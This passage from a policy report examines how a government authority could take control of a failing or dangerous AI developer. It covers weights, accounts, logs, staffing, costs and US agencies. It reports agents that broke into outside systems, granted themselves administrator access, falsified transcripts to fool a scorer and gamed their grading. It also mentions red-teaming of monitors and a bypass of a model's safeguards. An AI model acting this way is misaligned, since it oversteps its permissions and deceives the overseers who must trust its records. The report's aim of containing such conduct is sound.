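The authority should secure the model weights first, because mistakes with them, unlike most others, can't be reversed. To do this, it needs to know where every copy is. A developer keeps copies on the computers that train models and on those that serve customers, often in several countries, as well as in backups and sometimes with cloud companies. The authority also needs to find the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, and any new models the developer has made from old ones.

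Weights are very large files, so the authority could begin by blocking large transfers out of the developer's systems. It could then suspend everyone's permission to copy weights, move the copies that no customer needs into restricted storage and replace the encryption keys. It should destroy nothing at this stage, because it may need the weights as evidence or want to sell them.

The most likely failure is missing a copy of a model. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down the main model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. This took nine days even though OpenAI's staff knew their own systems, so outsiders without an up-to-date inventory would probably take longer.

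Next, or at the same time if it has enough people, the team takes over the administrator accounts. A bank's branches close at the weekend, but a developer serves customers around the clock, so engineers have to do this while the systems are running. They would first create and test their own administrator accounts. Cloud companies could help by recognising the authority as the account holder and resetting the main passwords. The team would then remove other people's access in stages, starting with accounts that can copy weights or create further accounts.

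The team may disable an account that the customer service depends on if it removes too much access at once, but someone may get back in if it removes too little. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, but that alone would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give themselves new administrator access. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems. An authority in the same position would have to replace both the credentials and the keys that create them.

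The team must also preserve the logs, the automatic records of what people and programs have done. It needs to know which systems keep logs and how soon they overwrite them, and it should copy the logs to storage outside the developer's network, where nobody, including the team's own engineers, can edit them. Preserving evidence can conflict with the need to act quickly, since rebuilding a compromised machine may erase the evidence on it. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it also cleared the first message board, although it had saved the underlying storage.

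Even complete logs may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. These falsifications were small experiments, and the agents' recorded reasoning showed that they intended to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But the team could not rule out subtler changes. An authority would therefore need to compare the agents' transcripts with records from systems the agents could not access, such as a cloud company's network logs.

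### The first days

Once the weights are reasonably secure, the authority has to decide what may keep running. For each training run, test and group of internal agents, it needs to know which model is being used and what that model can reach, such as the internet, the developer's code or passwords. After an insolvency, the main reason to pause work is cost. If the concern is danger, the safest starting point is to pause every use in which the suspect model can run commands, then restart each one after a check. A pause need not waste a training run, because engineers can resume from the latest checkpoint.

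OpenAI did something similar. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that provided sandboxes for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that pause lasted two weeks.

According to the same report, OpenAI placed extra security limits on its forthcoming Astra model on 7 August because of early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent, and researchers shifted about 85 per cent of the freed computing power to other models. If an authority paused one model without deciding what the idle computers could be used for, engineers might therefore start new work on them, perhaps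 with a closely related model.

It also has to settle who can order a pause. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is building tools to halt tests across all its systems, and plans to specify who may stop work, isolate computers and approve a restart. A supervisor could require every developer to have such tools and rehearse using them, so that a takeover team would not have to track down thousands of running agents.

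OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI systems check other models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An authority should treat such monitoring as one of several sources of warning.

Customers still need service during the takeover. The authority has to know which customers provide essential services, which models they use and what those models need to run. Its work is much easier if the developer keeps research and customer systems separate. In July, OpenAI could shut down a large part of its research systems without interrupting its products.

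However, one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also publicly available. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved and ran without some of the public version's safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. An authority would have had to decide within days whether to rely on that result. It could choose an option between full service and none, such as stopping the model from running commands, limiting it to essential customers or moving them to an older model.

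A service can also fail because a cloud company suspends an account over an unpaid bill, or because a security certificate expires after the only person who knew about it has left. On the first day, the authority should ask engineers for a list of everything that will stop working within a month if nobody attends to it.

The developer's security staff have to keep working throughout the takeover, because it involves hundreds of account changes and large file movements that look much like an attack and could hide a real theft. These staff know what normal activity looks like and can warn newcomers when something is wrong. The authority should give them a schedule of planned changes and tell them to investigate everything else.

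### Dependence on the developer's own models

Pausing a developer's models also takes away tools its engineers use all day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

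The dependence extends beyond research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company produces more than 85 per cent of their AI output through Codex, its agent product. A takeover team would need lawyers to interpret contracts and recruiters to replace people who leave.

Some human alternatives to the agents are also disappearing. OpenAI found that fewer researchers were attending the sessions where other teams help them fix failed experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Researchers were also posting less in one of the main channels where they ask colleagues for technical help. If an authority switched off the agents, staff might have to restart these arrangements during an emergency.

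The running-time figures do not measure how much slower the work would become without the agents, because some of the agents' activity is wasted. OpenAI's agents completed only 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. Losing the agents might therefore harm routine monitoring most. Keeping inference running would depend mainly on human engineers with or without the agents.

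A takeover team investigating a dangerous model may have too much material to read without AI, but if it uses the developer's models, it may be relying on a model involved in the conduct under investigation. Wijk and colleagues had this problem with some 1,300 very long transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI credits, and they mostly delegated the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

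The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. The investigators found no sign of deliberate lying but were not confident that they would have noticed it. They still thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

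An authority could reduce the risk by using a model from a different source. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. An authority can run an open model on its own computers, so the developer cannot alter it or switch it off, and no competitor receives the evidence. The best open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, but the authority could have two unrelated models examine the same records and have people investigate any disagreements.

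The authority could pause the suspect model and let staff use an older one for engineering work under tight limits. Agents running on the older model could read code and suggest changes, but a person would approve anything that affected passwords, weights or customers. Engineering would be slower than normal, but it could continue without giving the agents unsupervised access.

jhallard expects automation to make developers easier for governments to control, because power will shift from researchers who can resign to a small group of executives whom officials can replace. But an authority that replaced the executives would then depend on the models to keep the company working. In a case of danger, those are the workers it has most reason to distrust.

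### The first weeks

Before deciding the company's future, the authority has to find out what the company's models can do, how they behave when given tools, and what caused the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full investigation should answer, including whether agents deceived people, whether they would behave worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

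The July inquiry was much narrower. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, and they worked from about 285 selected transcripts. They found gaps, returned twice and received the records of nearly all the agents involved. They could not run the main model, search OpenAI's systems directly or examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators never learned why many of the agents stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July.

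The METR team questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had compiled its records. A resolution authority could demand the access that the team lacked, but it would still need the developer's staff to explain the data. It would have to finish such interviews before the researchers left for other jobs.

OpenAI has since identified several likely causes. Training had rewarded some agents for complicated forms of cheating, and the models rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. An authority could use findings like these to design its own tests. It might give retrained models impossible tasks in a sealed environment and see whether they stop, ask for help or look for a way out.

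A good test result would not prove that a model was safe, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The July agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would grade them. They guessed wrong, which also shows how hard it is to predict a model's behaviour from the design of a test. The authority would need to keep monitoring any model it allowed back into use.

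The authority could then continue the business, transfer it or close it. Continuing makes sense if customers depend on the models, the tests show no serious danger and the money will last. The authority could restart uses one at a time, as OpenAI did after the incident, beginning with those that give a model the least access. The main risk is that officials under pressure from customers or creditors will treat each uneventful restart as proof that the next will be safe.

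To transfer the business, the authority must hand over much more than the model's weights. The new operator also needs the software that runs the model efficiently, suitable chips, customer account data, any licences that can legally be transferred, and the filters, instructions and monitoring normally used with the model. The July tests showed what a model can do without some of these protections, so a buyer that received only the weights might get a more dangerous product than the one customers had been using.

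The two operators would have to run the model side by side and compare the results before moving customers across in groups. Every additional copy of the model would increase the risk of theft until the authority had confirmed that the old copies were deleted. Bidders would also want to see the test results before making an offer, which rules out a sale over the first weekend.

If the authority decides to close the developer, it has to give essential customers time to switch, unless the danger is too great to wait. It then stops inference, cancels the remaining accounts and decides what to do with the weights. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model from July and barred its researchers from using it. An authority might likewise keep one sealed copy for the courts and safety research, but it would have to guard that copy for years. Even if it destroyed every copy on its inventory,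 it could not prove that nobody had taken another before it arrived.

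## The people, computing power and secure facilities required

Most of the people who can run a frontier developer's systems already work for that developer. A resolution authority could not afford to keep a second team on staff in case the developer fails. It needs a smaller group who can direct the developer's engineers, check their work and take over a few critical tasks. It also needs secure facilities and enough computing power to test the models independently.

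| Resource | What the authority needs it for | Permanent or surge |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run large training and inference systems | Directing and checking the developer's engineers | Small permanent core, mostly surge |
| Security specialists | Finding weights, taking over accounts and keys, watching for theft | Permanent core, with surge staff for night and weekend monitoring |
| Model evaluators | Judging whether a model is safe to restart | Mostly permanent |
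| Receivership lawyers | Contracts, court orders and claims against the company | A few permanent, with law firms on call |
| Finance staff | Paying wages and suppliers, valuing the business | Mostly surge |
| Cleared facilities | Holding sealed weights and classified evidence | Permanent |
| Reserved computing power | Testing models and searching logs | Small permanent cluster, with more on call |

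The division between permanent and on-call resources depends mainly on what the authority could obtain within a few days. Large firms hire out accountants and lawyers at short notice, but the authority could not build a secure facility that quickly. Evaluators and security specialists are scarce, and they have plenty to do even in a year without failures, such as checking developers' inventories of model weights and running rehearsals.

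### Computing power and a secure site

The authority would keep customers' services running on the developer's own computers, so it would not need a data centre as large as the developer's. It would still need a separate cluster for work it cannot trust to those computers, such as testing a suspect model in isolation.

The most detailed proposal for such a cluster comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo. The memo proposes enlarging CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, previously the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It cites other researchers' estimate that evaluating frontier models would take only 128 to 512 advanced GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1.

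By rough arithmetic, this range seems reasonable. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, each taking up one byte, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill 25 chips, and the model might need 32 to run. A cluster of 128 chips could then run four copies at once, and one of 512 could run sixteen. Either cluster would be enough for testing, but far too small to serve a large developer's customers.

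The building is harder to provide than the chips. FAS recommends an air-gapped facility (one with no connection to outside networks) that could withstand attacks by hostile states. Without one, FAS warns, the centre would run an unacceptable risk of theft if it held model weights. Under the memo's timetable, construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the programme. In the meantime, CAISSI could use classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

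An AI authority without a secure facility would have to guard the weights on the developer's premises, even if thieves were already copying them from there. Even with a facility, the authority would not always move the weights, because each transfer creates another copy to protect. After an ordinary insolvency, leaving them in place would often be safer.

### Two estimates for a testing centre

FAS estimates that its enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It compares these costs with Britain's initial £100 million for its own AI institute and the $400 million to $600 million that the Department of Energy typically spends to build a supercomputing facility. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Of all staff, 40 to 60 per cent would work on research and testing and 25 to 35 per cent on security, with the rest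 in policy and support.

The think tank Institute for Progress recommends $84 million a year for CAISSI, compared with an operating budget of about $15 million in the 2026 financial year. A limited version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the president requested for 2027.

IFP based its estimate on the jobs that the government's AI Action Plan gives to CAISSI. It worked out how many people each job would take and priced them at about $350,000 each, for a salary of $195,200 and associated costs. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. IFP then added leadership and support staff, plus 10 per cent for other overheads. To that total it added 10 per cent for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. By these figures, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and $5.7 million of computing a year.

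Both estimates cover testing models and advising the government, but not running a company. Neither includes a round-the-clock team to keep a developer's customers connected, or the accountants and lawyers to deal with its suppliers and creditors. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $190 million a day, so IFP's annual budget would cover them for less than half a day. The estimates are still useful for pricing the evaluators, secure site and test cluster that a resolution authority would also need.

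### Illustration: a takeover team for one developer

The figures below are an illustration, not a published estimate. They are for a case where one developer with one main family of models has failed and most of its engineers stay at work. The authority's team directs the engineers and checks their work for the first 30 days.

Some roles need people on duty at all hours, in three eight-hour shifts. A week has 168 hours, so filling one such post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for illness and handovers. The other roles follow ordinary working hours, with some weekend cover.

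| Role | On duty per shift | People needed | Permanent | Surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty director, who can order a pause | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Inference engineers | 4 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Training-system engineers | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Security specialists for weights, accounts and keys | 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Log and network analysts | 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Model evaluators | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Contacts for cloud and data-centre companies | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
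| Receivership lawyers | Daytime | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Finance staff and valuers | Daytime | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Personnel and retention staff | Daytime | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Contacts for customers and government | Daytime | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **110** | **46** | **64** |

At IFP's rate, the 46 permanent staff would cost about $16 million a year. If the authority had to spend $1 million on each of the 36 in round-the-clock roles to compete with industry, the total would be about $40 million. Paying 64 surge staff $5,000 a day each for 30 days would cost just under $10 million. These sums are small compared with the $3 billion a month that a large developer might need to keep operating. Finding dozens of trustworthy specialists in a few days would be much harder than paying them.

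The permanent team could cover much of the first week by working longer hours. If staff worked twelve-hour shifts and a 60-hour week, each round-the-clock post would take three people instead of five. The authority would then need only about 14 surge staff for those posts immediately, mostly inference engineers and log analysts, while the rest travelled or finished their existing work. It could not keep this schedule for long, because tired engineers are more likely to lock out the wrong account.

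The most important assumption is that the developer's own engineers stay. If many of them left, 110 outsiders could probably still secure the weights and shut the models down, but they might not be able to keep a complicated service running.

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

jhallard explains why so much of a developer's knowledge is unwritten. Developers have no settled recipe for building a leading model. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons that nobody understands, and researchers choose many settings under time pressure, partly by instinct. Their expertise is also divided among narrow specialities, so one researcher often cannot replace another. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, which leaves them free to move when they like.

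In jhallard's scenario, each departure makes the next more likely. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior researchers who object to the government's demands. Colleagues take over systems they do not know well, and managers lose time reorganising. Investors then lose confidence, employees' shares fall in value, and people who joined for the money begin to leave.

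Staff might not leave in that order after a takeover. In an insolvency, employees' shares could be worthless from the first day, so those who joined for the money might leave first. If the authority had stepped in because of a dangerous model, some safety researchers might stay because they supported the intervention.

The essay gives no figures for how quickly people would leave. Its best real example is Meta, which hired leading researchers on packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up with the top American developers by early 2026. That suggests money alone cannot assemble a leading team, but it is weaker evidence about whether money could keep an existing team together for six months.

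The authority most needs to keep the people who run inference, control the keys and understand the logs. While a developer is healthy, its supervisor could require it to name at least two people who can operate each critical system, and then check that the second person can do so.

### Ways to keep people or borrow them

The simplest way to keep essential employees is retention pay. Suppose the authority offered 200 of them $2 million each to stay for six months. That would total $400 million, about 2 per cent of the $18 billion needed to cover a $3 billion monthly gap over the same period. The authority could pay part of each bonus only after the employee had written down how a system works and a colleague had run it from those instructions.

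Bonuses would work better on some employees than others. jhallard observes that many leading researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the purpose of their work. A clear promise about how the government would and would not use the models might matter more to them than cash. Operations and security engineers may respond more to bonuses, and the authority needs them more urgently.

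Retention pay does not help the authority recruit its own permanent specialists. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another FAS memo, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum for most US government workers, and senior researchers at least five times that maximum. Federal agencies can use special hiring rules to exceed the normal limit. A full exemption from the pay scale would be affordable for a permanent technical team of a few dozen people.

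Alternatively, the government could pay a contractor to run a laboratory outside the civil service, as the memo proposes for the Commerce Department. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works this way. FAS compares its proposal with the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories of this type have taken around 18 months to set up. FAS expects that the freedom to publish research would attract people who could earn more in industry. A takeover team would find it harder to offer that freedom because much of its work would be secret.

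Secondments would give the authority access to people it could not employ all year. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also propose changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from bodies such as universities, so that agencies could borrow from private companies too. They argue more broadly that governments should employ more AI experts than they currently need, because governments cannot recruit them quickly in a crisis.

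The authority could not use every member of a reserve. Those who worked for the failed developer could not check it independently, and those who worked for its competitors would stand to gain from its failure. If the whole industry were attacked, developers would also be reluctant to release their staff. Former developer employees, university researchers and national laboratory staff would be more dependable. They would need regular practice, since their knowledge of each company's systems would soon go out of date.

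Shares create a similar conflict. FAS points out that top researchers may own stock in private AI companies, which complicates government employment. An engineer who owned shares in a competitor could profit from a decision to keep the failed developer's models offline. The authority would have to make permanent staff sell such shares, and record reservists' holdings so that it could exclude those with a conflict from a particular case.

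Security clearances would narrow the choice further. jhallard notes that many employees of frontier developers hold work visas or dual citizenship, and that clearance requirements can divide a workforce. If the authority required clearance for entry, it might shut out the people who knew how the systems worked. It could instead keep classified evidence in separate rooms and let the developer's existing staff continue their ordinary work under supervision.

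Before a failure, the authority could sign contracts with rival developers that fix the price at which they would serve essential customers for a few months. Borrowing rivals' engineers is riskier, because the engineers would see the failed company's weights and methods. Rivals might also move slowly if they expected to win the company's customers anyway. It would be safer to contract with rivals for computing power and for serving customers, and to keep their staff out of the building.

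Competition law might also make it harder for companies to plan such help together. Winter and Bullock propose legal protection for developers that share approved kinds of safety information. An AI resolution statute could extend similar protection to emergency contracts, as long as the authority ran the negotiations and the companies did not discuss prices with one another.

Joint exercises would address unwritten knowledge most directly. The authority's engineers could visit a developer and try to restart part of its inference service from written instructions while the usual operators watched in silence. Each time an operator had to intervene, the developer would learn of a gap in its instructions. The teams could then practise changing administrator accounts on a copy of the system. Developers change their systems often, so the teams would need to repeat the exercise at least every few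 months.

Small outside teams have already tested developers' internal defences. METR, an independent evaluator, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 to attack some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. Later that year, another METR employee spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. They show that a developer can admit hostile testers without stopping its business, though neither exercise tested a change of control.

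### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's most extensive recent study shows how much a small team can learn from a willing developer. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At IFP's rate, the staff time would cost less than $200,000.

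METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most employees. This information would help an AI authority, because a developer's most capable model may never have been seen by the public.

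Internal access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company had publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version of its report, it was less certain and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

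According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but have to trust its judgment about much of the evidence.

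METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An AI authority with a legal right to inspect would not depend on companies' consent, though it would still have to withhold trade secrets from the public. The statute could let judges and legislative auditors see the unredacted evidence so that they could check the authority's reasoning from outside.

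In mid-October, while the study was still under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in a company they assess. Recruitment can also compromise independence. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the assessment team, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. An AI authority could bar its inspectors from joining a developer for a period after examining it, but that would make the posts harder to fill.

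METR was studying the pace of research, so even full publication would not have shown a takeover team where the weights were stored or who controlled the keys. An authority would have to collect that information itself and protect it. Outside evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A central list of where every developer's weights are stored and who holds the keys would be far more valuable to a thief, so the authority would need its secure facility before it began compiling one.

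## American bodies that could take the role

No American body can lawfully take control of an AI developer today, so every candidate fails the first of the five selection tests and would need a new law. CAISI employs people who test frontier models, the Commerce Department's export officials have made a developer switch off two models, and the FDIC regularly runs failed companies, but no single body can do all three.

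### CAISSI

CAISI has a strong technical claim to the role because its main job is evaluating frontier models. It works with the leading American developers and has published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a June letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

The centre is far too small to carry out a takeover itself. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Institute for Progress puts the centre's operating budget at about $15 million. At the institute's rate per person, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, whereas the illustrative takeover team had 46 permanent staff.

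In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISSI a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The cap might matter more than the budget in a takeover, because a government can raise money faster than it can hire engineers.

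Even if the bill passes, Congress must appropriate the money separately. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026 and holds most programmes at their 2026 level, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Any authority that depends on annual appropriations also risks having a developer fail during a government shutdown.

CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent agency, is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In his letter, Senator Budd asked the White House to let it resume publishing, and in August other members of Congress began asking for an explanation.

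Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

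Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but the critics' concern is more serious for a resolution authority. If the authority took over a company because of CAISSI's finding of danger, a judge would want to know whether the testers had reached that finding freely. The halt to publication makes this harder to establish, because outside researchers cannot check the centre's recent work.

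The government has also given some of the most sensitive testing to another agency. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The assessment uses a classified benchmark, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing.

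### The Commerce Department's export controls

Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped two models anyway, using a power Congress had granted to control exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can require a single company, by letter, to get a licence for a particular export without first making a general rule.

Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights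 AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to take them down.

The complaint came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon had told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about a way round Fable's safeguards. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic maintains that officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. The company says it had seen the technique find a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

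Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on that model. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

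It is unclear whether the order was lawful. The letter cited one provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and another on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export.

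Commerce could reply that foreign competitors can copy many of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this makes access an export. The export rules restrict giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code but not the version that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

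The best argument for giving the bureau a role is that it has stopped a frontier model on a Friday evening without waiting for Congress. Its legal position would be stronger if it restricted model weights instead of access, since Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both say the rules fit weights better. During a takeover, an AI authority could ask the bureau to block transfers of weights to foreign companies or data centres.

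But an export order can only prohibit, so the bureau could not use one to take over administrator accounts, pay for computing power or move customers to another supplier. The June order was also poorly suited to containing a dangerous model. Its terms did not stop Americans from using Fable, and the worldwide shutdown happened only because Anthropic could not separate its users by citizenship. A developer that checked citizenship could have kept its American service and internal agents running. Yet the order cut off foreign researchers whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

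The episode also raised doubts about political independence. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, told Axios that the country needs a technically capable agency to examine how developers build and test their models. She wants each company's most capable models assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of relying on a rushed check before release. An AI authority would need similar access to prepare to take over a developer.

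### Homeland Security and the AI Kill Switch Act

A bipartisan bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps companies deal with cyberattacks.

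The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million from covered AI systems in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. CISA would update both definitions every year. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down, and they would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

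The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- a system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
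- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's. The company would have to preserve the model weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

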